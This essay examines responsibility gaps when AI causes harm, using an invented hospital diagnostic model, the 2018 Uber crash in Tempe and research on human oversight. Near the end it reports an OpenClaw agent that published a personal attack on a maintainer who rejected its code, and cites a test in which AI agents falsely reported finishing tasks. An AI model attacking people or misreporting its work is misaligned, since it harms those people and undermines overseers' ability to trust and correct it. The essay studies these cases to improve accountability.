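An invented example shows what happens when nobody is careless. A hospital diagnoses 10,000 patients a year, and its doctors misdiagnose 5% of them, or 500 patients. After thorough testing, the hospital hands the task to a diagnostic model that misdiagnoses 2%, or 200 patients. The decision results in 300 fewer wrong diagnoses a year, so it is hard to call it a mistake.

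Ana is one of the 200. The model missed her cancer, and she wants to know who is to blame. The developers built a model that outperforms doctors and reported its error rate honestly. The doctors followed a procedure they had good reason to trust. The managers who adopted the model knew it would fail some patients but did not know which ones.

She may also be worse off because of their decision. Suppose the doctors would have misdiagnosed 80 of the same 200 patients. The model then avoids 420 of the doctors' 500 errors but makes 120 new ones. If Ana is among those 120, a doctor would have found her cancer.

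Tracing leads from her misdiagnosis to the decision to adopt the model. The managers controlled that decision and foresaw the kind of harm that followed, so they met both conditions that Matthias thought nobody could meet. Yet they do not seem culpable. Tracing transfers blame from an earlier decision to a later harm, and here the earlier decision deserves no blame because the managers, unlike the drunk driver, had a good reason for taking the risk. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) suggests that deciding to risk a bad outcome may not be enough for moral responsibility if the decision is justified and neither negligent nor reckless.

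The managers' defence is a justification, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish from an excuse. People with an excuse, such as coercion or innocent ignorance, have done something wrong but do not deserve blame for it. People with a justification did nothing wrong, because a stronger obligation outweighed the one they did not meet. The managers do not need to plead ignorance, since they would make the same decision again given the same figures.

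Tracing still identifies people who can tell Ana why the hospital adopted the model, how they tested it and how many errors they expected. The hospital can also compensate patients like her. If it refuses to explain or pay, it adds gaps in answerability and liability that it could easily have avoided, and its managers may well be to blame for those gaps.

The answer changes if the 2% is an average of very different error rates. Suppose an old scanner produced the images for 500 of the patients. The model gets 100 of these patients wrong and 100 of the other 9,500, so the total is still 200. The doctors would have got about 25 of the 500 wrong, a quarter as many as the model. If the hospital had compared results by scanner, it could have left this group to the doctors and reduced total errors to about 125.

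If any competent hospital would have made that comparison, tracing now leads to a culpable omission. A doctor would have correctly diagnosed at least 75 of the 100 patients in this group whom the model misdiagnosed, although the hospital may not be able to tell which ones. The managers' overall decision still saved 300 people from a wrong diagnosis, but that does not excuse the careless part of it. More care would not have removed the problem entirely, because the model would still have misdiagnosed 100 patients whose scans came from the newer machines.

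Whether the hospital's blameless errors are responsibility gaps depends partly on how we define the term. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a careful driver who has her car checked regularly and is blameless when a wheel unforeseeably comes off. We could likewise call the hospital blameless and Ana's misdiagnosis an accident. Her case may seem different because if a doctor had missed the cancer through inattention, Ana could have blamed the doctor. Himmelreich similarly defines a case as a responsibility gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

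Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison the "anthropomorphic mistake". They think it makes more sense to compare a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons with a young child, whom nobody would blame either. They are right that we can't learn what the model deserves by comparing it with a doctor. But the comparison shows how Ana's position has changed, because the model does a job once done by someone she could question and, if he had been careless, blame.

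### Whether the real problem is missing control

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that responsibility gaps do not exist and that philosophers should worry instead about *control gaps*. In their later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that an agent has a control gap when the control it has falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver, for example, has too little of it. A machine may have none, but its makers can design it to behave as if it had some.

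In practice, the test is whether the agent exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk. Machines may have to meet a higher standard than people, because we might forgive a flaw that is part of being human but not a similar one that an engineer could remove. The hospital therefore cannot defend its model just by showing that it performs better than the doctors. With the old scanner, the model has a control gap before it misdiagnoses anyone, and the people who should have prevented the gap are already at fault.

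Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who take part directly in what a system does, from "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. Enablers can close a control gap by making the agent a full moral agent, which may be possible for a company but not for today's machines. They can also add safety barriers, restrict the conditions of use (for instance, by keeping drones away from built-up areas), or give operators the understanding and means to intervene.

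This account fits well with Johnson's, since it treats dangerous machines as the result of decisions that people could have made differently. It is also more useful to a designer, who can reduce a risk without first deciding who would deserve blame. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far when they say that a control gap always means the machine's enablers failed in their duty. Suppose a fault that no reasonable test could have revealed makes the hospital's model dangerously unreliable. Nobody would knowingly accept that risk, yet the enablers did everything their duty required.

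Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that the resulting harm is a blameless accident. But then a machine has exposed people to an unacceptable risk and hurt some of them, and no one is to blame. Matthias would call that a responsibility gap, and his worry applies whatever name we give it.

### Whether gaps are old and unavoidable

Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are a reason to avoid AI. He holds that the consequences of an act never affect how much blame a person deserves or what the person is to blame for. Whatever an AI system does after someone deploys it is a consequence of deploying it. On his view, then, no one is ever morally responsible for harm that an AI system causes, so every such harm involves a responsibility gap.

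Demirtas defends this view by asking which consequences could matter. They cannot all matter, because if you flip a light switch that someone has secretly wired to a torture machine next door, the victim's pain does not make you blameworthy. If only the consequences you expected, or should have expected, matter, then your expectations count and not the actual results, since those consequences may never happen. A third possibility is that consequences matter when they are both expected and actual. He replies that if the fact that a consequence happened is not enough by itself, it is mere insistence to say that it matters in combination with expectation.

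That reply is too quick, because two conditions can matter together even if neither is sufficient alone. A lottery player wins only if she bought a ticket and her number came up. Someone who thinks results matter could similarly say that foresight limits what we can blame a person for, and the outcome determines which of those things count against her. This makes the view coherent, though it does not prove that results matter.

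Demirtas applies his own view to a soldier who skips the required inspections and deploys a drone that kills a bystander. On this view, she is to blame for deploying it carelessly, and would be just as much to blame if it had hurt no one. Her superiors can therefore still punish her. She may also owe the bystander's family amends, since people can have such duties without being to blame. For example, someone who takes another person's property by mistake has to return it. If the soldier had taken every precaution, the death would be like one caused by a stray arrow. Demirtas argues that anyone who rejects AI weapons because of responsibility gaps should also reject arrows, rifles and tanks.

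He thinks AI differs from these older tools at most in degree. Cars malfunction unpredictably too, and a well-designed AI system may cause fewer unexpected harms than the tool it replaces. He argues that the people who use a learning machine are just as responsible even if, as an objector might say, unpredictability is a fault in a car but a feature of a learning machine.

If Demirtas is right, people cannot choose whether to have responsibility gaps, because every action with a harmful consequence creates one. On his view, even a murderer is morally responsible only for what he willed and tried to do, not for his victim's death. Matthias had a different worry, that with learning machines there might be no culpable act. How often that happens depends on what people build and how carefully they test it, and a difference of degree can matter a great deal when a single model diagnoses every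 patient in a hospital.

Demirtas's account does explain well why, in the hospital example, Ana's misdiagnosis does not reduce the credit the managers deserve for a careful decision. He says that a soldier who deploys an AI system to save civilians likewise deserves as much praise if the system unexpectedly fails as if it works.

### Decisions under pressure or without knowledge

People whose choices create a gap may have had less freedom than the word "choice" suggests. For example, a company may release an unpredictable system because it expects that a rival would otherwise release one first, and then argue that the gap would have arisen anyway. Frankfurt's example of Jones counts against this defence. If Jones is responsible even though Black would have ensured the same result, then a company that releases the system for its own profit can be responsible even though its rival was ready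 to do the same.

Pressure can reduce blame, so a company that will collapse unless it keeps up has a better defence. Still, we do not normally accept the threat of bankruptcy as an excuse for selling cars with bad brakes.

Competition is a stronger objection to the idea that each company could have prevented the gap. A regulator may be able to prevent it when no single company can, by requiring every competitor to test its systems and name someone who will answer for them. In that case, the regulator's decision matters most. But competitors may operate in several countries, with no regulator that has authority over all of them. The companies' decisions would still cause the gap, though perhaps no one would have had the power to prevent it.

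People may also create a gap without knowing it. As Johnson notes, many technologies are incomprehensible to some people but not to others. Suppose the hospital never learns that the developer tested its model only on images from new scanners. If the developer hid this, the developer is at fault and the hospital has a good excuse. If the information was in the manual, the hospital's ignorance is its own fault. If neither had reason to think the type of scanner mattered, their decisions led to the harm without making anyone culpable for it.

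### Gaps that no one chose

Responsibility gaps can result entirely from people's decisions even if nobody decides to create one, just as drivers can cause a traffic jam that none of them chose. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that an organisation's procedures can lead it to a decision that none of its members directly supports. Suppose three hospital managers must decide whether a model is ready to deploy. They all believe that it must be accurate enough, that staff must be able to supervise it, and that its records must be good enough to investigate errors. Their rule is to vote on each condition separately and deploy the model if all three get a majority. If each manager thinks a different condition is unmet, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the hospital deploys a model that all three managers think isn't ready.

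| | Accurate enough? | Supervision adequate? | Records adequate? | Ready to deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the rule, the hospital must deploy a model that every manager thinks is not ready. Someone chose the rule, and any manager who noticed the result could have objected and is to blame if they said nothing. But if each manager filled in a form honestly and never saw the others' answers, it is much harder to find a culpable decision, even though the whole process consisted of decisions.

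Johnson argues that in such cases each person is accountable for their own contribution. After an accident, investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, whether the parts met their specifications, and whether the users followed the instructions. Investigators will often find a fault this way, but the faults they find may not add up to as much blame as the harm seems to warrant.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm is more optimistic about automated cars, which he sees as partners in collaborations with humans. He thinks they pose no challenge to human responsibility as long as people can update and control them, even indirectly. De Jong (2019) replies in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* that many people may be involved without obviously collaborating. A car's owner and a software supplier may never have heard of each other, so it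 is unclear who was collaborating on the drive.

*Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that every responsibility gap from new AI systems comes down to one of two older problems, either how to divide responsibility among many people or whether a group can itself be responsible. The managers' vote fits this claim, but Ana's case does not. If a single doctor had built, tested and used the model with the same care and results, she would have had no one to share responsibility with, and she would still not be to blame for missing Ana's cancer.

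## How responsibility is lost among many people: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

Ana would have had no one to blame even if a single doctor had done all the work. But in many real accidents, several people did something wrong, and it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It does not depend on AI, and many of the best-known examples that Da Silva surveys are large disasters caused by people.

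The problem can arise because each contribution is small. If twenty engineers each accept a delay of 0.03 seconds in a braking system, the brakes act 0.6 seconds late, and a car at 45 mph travels another 40 feet. It can also arise because nobody has all the facts. A mechanic may know that a truck's brakes are weak while the dispatcher knows that today's route is steep, and neither knows enough to keep the truck in the depot. Sometimes an organisation never assigns a task to anyone, so everyone can truthfully say it wasn't their job.

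People also take more risks when they rely on someone else to catch their mistakes. Suppose an experimental car misjudges a pedestrian once in every 1,000 hours, and a backup braking system, a driver and a second observer would each catch nine out of ten of these mistakes. If they fail independently, all three miss one mistake in 1,000, so the car hits someone about once in a million hours. An engineer who switches off the backup brakes raises the risk to once in 100,000 hours, which may seem acceptable with two people watching the road. A manager who removes the observer may accept the same tenfold increase, counting on the backup brakes. Together they have raised the risk a hundredfold, though each accepted only a tenfold increase.

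Uber had made both of these changes to its test cars before one of them killed a pedestrian.

### The last six seconds

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Uber's experimental self-driving software had been in control of the car for about 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, employed by Uber to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

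The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in order to prevent others, and does not assign fault or blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's own records to reconstruct what happened:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
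|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
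| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |

The software predicted where an object would go from its past movement and from a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle in the next lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Each time it relabeled Herzberg, it therefore lost the evidence that she had been walking across the road. Objects labeled unknown had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were.

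Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg.

### Who decided what, and what they could have known

Uber's developers had not designed the software to account for people crossing between intersections. It could recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it did not assign that person the goal of crossing the road. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way. Uber also trained operators for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The trainers were preparing operators for a danger that the developers had left out of the software. Anyone who knew both facts had good reason to ask for a change, and the change was feasible.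 When Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, six months after the crash, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

The developers had also limited how the car could brake in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required slowing at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software delayed braking for one second. The delay gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision, the software only sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

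The one-second wait probably mattered less than the limits on braking. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, and had increased its braking at the permitted rate, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later removed the wait and quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase. The developers had reason to be cautious, since a car that brakes violently when it doesn't need to is also dangerous. But they had written the rules, so they knew what the car would do in an emergency, and they were counting on an alert operator.

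The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Before Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which command should take priority. Uber's engineers knew that they were removing a safeguard and that their own software would not brake as hard, though they could not have known that this particular pedestrian would need Volvo's automatic braking.

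Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each car. One was ready to take over, and the other used a laptop to record anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It argued that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person to do both jobs. The managers could have known that people are poor at watching automation that rarely fails. Psychologists had published evidence of this for decades, and in 2017 the NTSB had reported on a fatal crash in Florida in which the driver relied too heavily on his car's automation. A second person could have watched the road and might also have told Vasquez to put her phone away.

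With one operator in each car, supervision mattered more. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video unless someone had reported a problem. Uber had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, so managers knew that the ban alone did not work. Under Uber's rules, breaking the ban was grounds for dismissal, but the company dismissed nine operators and retrained the other nine.

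Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her performance in late 2017. On the night of the crash, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the road where the crash later happened. If she had done anything similar on earlier trips, a supervisor could have seen it in a few minutes of video.

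Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, despite having no experience in safety management. This helps explain how the other decisions came to be combined. Someone could defend switching off Volvo's automatic braking, or removing the second operator, as long as other safeguards remained, but no one had the specific job of checking which ones did. The division's leaders could have known about this gap without foreseeing a crash.

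Government officials left a similar job undone. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan to test automated cars with someone inside. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, invited companies to submit safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. The federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. This division does not fit well when a car shares control with the person supervising it. Arizona officials could have known of a stricter approach, since California had adopted rules for testing automated cars in 2014.

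Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". Most of the people who made these decisions met the looser standard of foresight, at least for the part of the risk they could see.

### Who answered for the death

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the software because her personal phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their tendency to become complacent, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors, noting that methamphetamine had probably impaired her.

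The board says this is not a ranking of blame, though it is easy to read it as one. The board reasoned that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. But the same kind of reasoning applies to the developers, whose later software would also have avoided it. So the fact that Vasquez could have prevented the death does not show that she was more to blame than others who could have prevented it.

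Prosecutors, unlike the board, had to decide whether to charge anyone. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had previously worked with Uber, so it handed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her decision removed the conflict, so she returned the case to Maricopa County to consider other charges.

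Maricopa County then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to ABC15. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that Uber had failed to take precautions and that, with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

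The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. Records show her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee. If they were right, she was still not watching the road, but Uber's messages may have helped distract her.

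Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme, as Fortune (2019) reports. Arizona's governor had already suspended Uber's permission to test there. These consequences fell on the company and do not show whether any particular manager did wrong.

Developers, managers, supervisors, executives and officials at two levels of government all made decisions that contributed to the crash, as did Vasquez and Herzberg. Only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. A criminal case is easiest to prove against the person closest to the harm. Vasquez had broken a rule she knew about, while convicting a manager for removing the second operator would have required proof of what that manager knew and how the decision led to the death. Her sentence therefore does not prove that the prosecutors treated her unfairly. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people moral crumple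 zones if they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, though Vasquez had more power than that.

The board's investigation report does not include the missing names either. It attributes almost every decision at Uber to the division as a whole. That suits an agency that wants to prevent the next crash, but Herzberg's family could not learn from the report which manager decided that one operator was enough.

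### Testing whether AI made a difference

The philosopher Joan Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* that AI's responsibility gap reduces to a problem of either many hands or group responsibility, depending on what kind of agency we think AI has.

To test the claim on the Tempe crash, we can imagine that one person made all of Uber's decisions. She knows that people cross the road between intersections and that her software does not account for this. She has limited the software's emergency braking, switched off Volvo's and removed the second operator, and she seldom checks on the remaining one. It would be easy to blame her for the crash. If the responsibility gap closes when one person has all the knowledge and control, then dividing them among many people created the gap, and Llorca Albareda is right about this case.

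People wrote the rule that erased an object's history whenever its label changed, and they could have tested that rule without knowing which objects would trigger it. Perhaps, as Matthias could argue, no engineer could have predicted that the software would switch between "vehicle" and "unknown object" several times in about a second. But everyone involved expected experimental software to make mistakes, which is why Uber put an operator in the car.

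Uber's self-driving division, taken as a single agent, had all the relevant knowledge, even if no single employee did. The NTSB attributes much of what went wrong to an inadequate safety culture, which is a fault of the organisation that is hard to assign to any one member. If companies can be culpable, as some philosophers believe, Uber is a good candidate. Polk's letter does not count against this because it concerns only criminal liability.

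Individuals and the company both seem to bear responsibility for the Tempe crash. A manager who removed a safeguard without asking what remained may deserve some blame even if the company does too. We can identify the people who limited the software's braking without settling what kind of agency the software had.

Tempe is an easy case for Llorca Albareda, however, because Uber neglected so much. If everyone had been as careful as the people in Ana's case, even one person with all their knowledge would not have been to blame.

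### Interviews about lost accountability

A single crash cannot show whether responsibility gets lost in the same ways elsewhere. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which no one can be held accountable for an AI system "regardless of effort". They began with 15 academic papers, then reanalysed 27 interviews from one of their earlier projects. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven were legal experts and seven worked on the social side of AI. One researcher sorted passages from all the transcripts into themes, and the team discussed and revised the results.

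They identified 20 themes in nine categories. Several directly describe the problem of many hands, including responsibility spreading across teams within a company or along a supply chain. Under "nominal responsibility", a person is formally in charge of something but lacks the authority to change it. In "diachronic erosion", accountability weakens over time as developers hand over their work and the system changes. "Criteria disengagement", which came only from the interviews, refers to standards that exist on paper but that the people building AI have never heard of or do not know how to apply.

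Nguyen and colleagues also asked how these conditions affect each other. They kept eight of 13 possible links, counting only those where at least three passages described one condition as producing or strengthening another. For instance, when many organisations contribute to a system, it becomes harder to trace what went wrong, and each organisation has someone else to blame. One engineer compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined an AI developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." Commercial secrecy also makes systems harder to understand, even when the technology itself is understandable.

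The study is a useful catalogue of mechanisms, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers found their interviewees through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and the number of passages on a theme partly reflects what people were asked. Its main claim, that accountability is impossible, holds only while the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same. Uber changed its arrangement within nine months of the crash by creating a safety department and putting a second operator back in each car. So the study is compatible with Johnson's view that gaps depend on human decisions, although the person harmed may have no power over those decisions.

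The researchers tested their list on OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had accounts on several sites under an identity that seemed human. For more than a week nobody could identify the person running it, so people who wanted to blame someone could see only the agent. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side.

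### How blaming the machine protects people

Many of us are willing to blame the machine even when the people behind it are easy to find. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments, each with 200 participants, that used descriptions based on real bail cases from Florida. Participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human for the same task, whether it made the decision or only gave advice. Yet they assigned the AI less responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task. This is odd, since we usually blame people for failing at something that was their job.

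In Tempe, the software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. If the explanation stops there, the blame falls on software, which cannot answer questions, pay compensation or regret what it did. Nobody asks who decided to discard her earlier positions, or who switched off the other brakes, and the people who made those choices do not have to lie or even defend themselves. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that treating an algorithm as the responsible party shields engineers, executives and institutions in this way.

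Their main example, a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, is less straightforward than they suggest. Families of patients who died allege that the company used an algorithm to deny the patients care after they left hospital, although it knew that 90% of the algorithm's denials were wrong. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. This defence points to the reviewers rather than the algorithm. If the allegations are true, it could protect executives just as well as blaming the algorithm would, by drawing attention away from the decision to keep using it. Similarly, the criminal case in Tempe concentrated on the person in the driver's seat.

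Killoran and Park think institutions should not ignore people who blame AI, because their complaints can help investigators find out what went wrong. Someone who says "I couldn't change what it decided" may have discovered that staff have no power to overrule the system, while "I don't know how it works" suggests a lack of transparency. Complaints are a sensible place to begin an investigation, but they can only describe what the person could see. The video of the Tempe crash could not have shown anyone that Uber had removed a second operator five months earlier, or that two radars used the same frequency. Investigators learned those things because they could question Uber's staff and examine its records.

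## When a human overseer can fairly be held responsible

A common way to prevent responsibility gaps is to put a person between an AI system's output and its effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions for this person. Someone *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. Someone *on the loop* watches the system and steps in when necessary, as Uber's operator was supposed to do in Tempe. Someone *over the loop* sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall results, which is less work, but they notice harm to individuals late.

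Giving someone one of these positions is much easier than giving them enough control and knowledge to deserve blame when something goes wrong.

### Why leave the decision to a person

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a company whose hiring software ranks applicants. April, a Black woman, applies for a management job, and the software ranks her last because of her race and gender. If the software rejects applicants automatically, no one at the company has rejected her.

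Baum and colleagues think people in April's position will often fail to find anyone to blame among those who built or bought the software. Many people contributed to the software, and they may have had no way to foresee its bias. Developers often have no data on applicants' sexual orientation, for instance, so they cannot easily test whether the software treats gay applicants worse. The software may even be the least biased anyone could build. In that case the company did nothing wrong by using it, just as Ana's hospital did nothing wrong by adopting a well-tested diagnostic model.

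They would therefore have a human resources manager, Herbert, make the final decision. He sees the recommendation, knows whom it affects and can reject it. Because others can blame him for a bad decision, he has a reason to be careful, and April has someone who may owe her an apology.

Herbert's involvement makes it possible, but not certain, that someone is to blame. If he takes every reasonable care and still turns April away unfairly, no one is to blame, as in Ana's case. Baum and colleagues also accept that some systems should run without someone in Herbert's role. Nobody needs to approve every film recommendation, and a driver may have no time to take over from a self-driving car that is safer than he is. They do not extend this exception to lethal autonomous weapons.

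### Why the person needs the system's reasons

Suppose Herbert rejects April because the software recommended it. A trustworthy organisation has certified the software, so he has no particular reason to suspect bias. He knows that he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, much as John knew he was pressing a button but not that he was starting a treadmill. He therefore fails the epistemic condition for being responsible for the discrimination, which is what was wrong with his decision. If the software had shown him that it relied heavily on April's college, hobbies and zip code, he might have noticed that the college is historically Black and checked how the software ranked similar applicants.

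Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert disagrees with the software. He reads the applications himself and puts April in his top three because she has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and a useful foreign language. The software leaves her out of its own. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without the software's reasons, Herbert cannot tell whether rejecting her would wrong her or whether keeping her on the shortlist would hurt the company. Baum and colleagues conclude that either choice would be arbitrary, and that he would not be directly responsible for it.

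They therefore argue that when Herbert and the software agree, its recommendation changes nothing. When the two disagree and his own reasons are not decisive, he cannot choose well without knowing the software's reasons. So unless the software provides them, it is either pointless or a threat to his responsibility.

Both sides of the dilemma are too strong, as Ana's hospital illustrates. Its doctors misdiagnose 500 of 10,000 patients, and the model misdiagnoses 200, including 80 that the doctors also misdiagnose. If a doctor and the model each give a yes-or-no answer for every patient, they agree on 9,460 patients. They are wrong about fewer than 1% of those, compared with 2% for the model alone, so their agreement is useful information. They disagree on the other 540 patients, and the model is right about 420 of them, or 78%. A doctor who defers to the model in these cases is not choosing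 arbitrarily, even if she doesn't know how it reached its answer.

Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can settle some disagreements. But the person and the system may have equally good records, and in hiring it is hard even to tell who chose well. Herbert has more than two options, though, because he could interview April or ask a colleague to read her application, if he has the time and authority.

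A doctor who always defers to the model adds nothing, since the hospital would make the same 200 errors without her. To improve on the model, she has to correct more errors among the 120 avoidable ones than she introduces among the 420 cases where the model is right and she is wrong. She therefore needs some way to tell the two groups apart.

Explanations might provide one, but they can also just make the advice more persuasive. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. An explanation is most useful when it gives the overseer something to check. Herbert can judge for himself whether a zip code is a good reason to reject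 someone. A doctor would have a much harder time checking an explanation that the model flagged a scan for its suspicious texture.

### What an overseer needs

An effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough time, an understanding of what the system is doing, the authority to overrule it, and the willingness to do so. Lacking one of the first four, such as the time to check a decision, may excuse an overseer who fails to intervene, but unwillingness usually does not.

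To have the power to intervene, an overseer must be able to pause or adjust a system, not only stop it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a car that parks itself. If a group of small children approaches, the driver needs to pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she needs to steer it herself for a moment or make it turn sooner. The car should then signal clearly that it is taking over the parking again, so that she does not wrongly believe she is still in control.

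The same idea applies to decisions. When software warns that a factory pump is about to fail, Herrmann wants the plant operator to be able to reject the warning or, for that case only, raise the threshold that triggered it. She could also try the new threshold on past cases to see whether it would have missed real failures. If she had to intervene constantly, he thinks the factory should replace or reconfigure the software.

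Time is especially scarce when an AI agent takes many actions on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical professor whose agent sorts her email, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she spent 90 seconds checking each of 40 items, she would use up the whole hour and might as well answer the email herself.

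Their solution, *anticipatory oversight*, moves much of her work to before and after the agent acts. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter, and when it must stop and ask her. Later she looks for patterns in what it did. For example, declining each meeting may have seemed reasonable, but over a week the agent may have turned away mostly students, who tend to ask at short notice. She would never have approved of that, so she changes the instructions.

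By then, some students have already lost their meetings. That is tolerable for meetings but not for surgery, so she has to rely on the agent stopping to ask before it does anything that can't be undone. Anticipatory oversight also takes time, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues insist that organisations treat this time as a requirement.

An overseer can understand a system without following its calculations. Herrmann thinks the driver should know whether a car is ignoring a tree because it lacks the right sensors or because it is misinterpreting its sensor data. The professor needs accurate records that she can read. Baum, Kiener and colleagues cite a test by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not. An overseer who saw only those reports would have had little reason to step in.

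An overseer can lack authority even when the controls work. A clerk may be able to click "reject", but have to defend every rejection to a supervisor who never questions an approval. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns of a similar problem for people who supervise swarms of drones in disasters. An organisation can reduce its duty of oversight to a prompt on a dashboard. The operator who confirms the prompt remains formally responsible, but may have no practical way to interrupt or question the process.

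### How AI advice affects people's judgement

Even an overseer with enough time and authority may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one way to measure it, which is to count how often people abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice from a machine.

Some people defer to a machine because correcting it takes more effort than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An employer who requires a written reason for rejecting an AI suggestion, but not for approving one, is therefore likely to get too many approvals.

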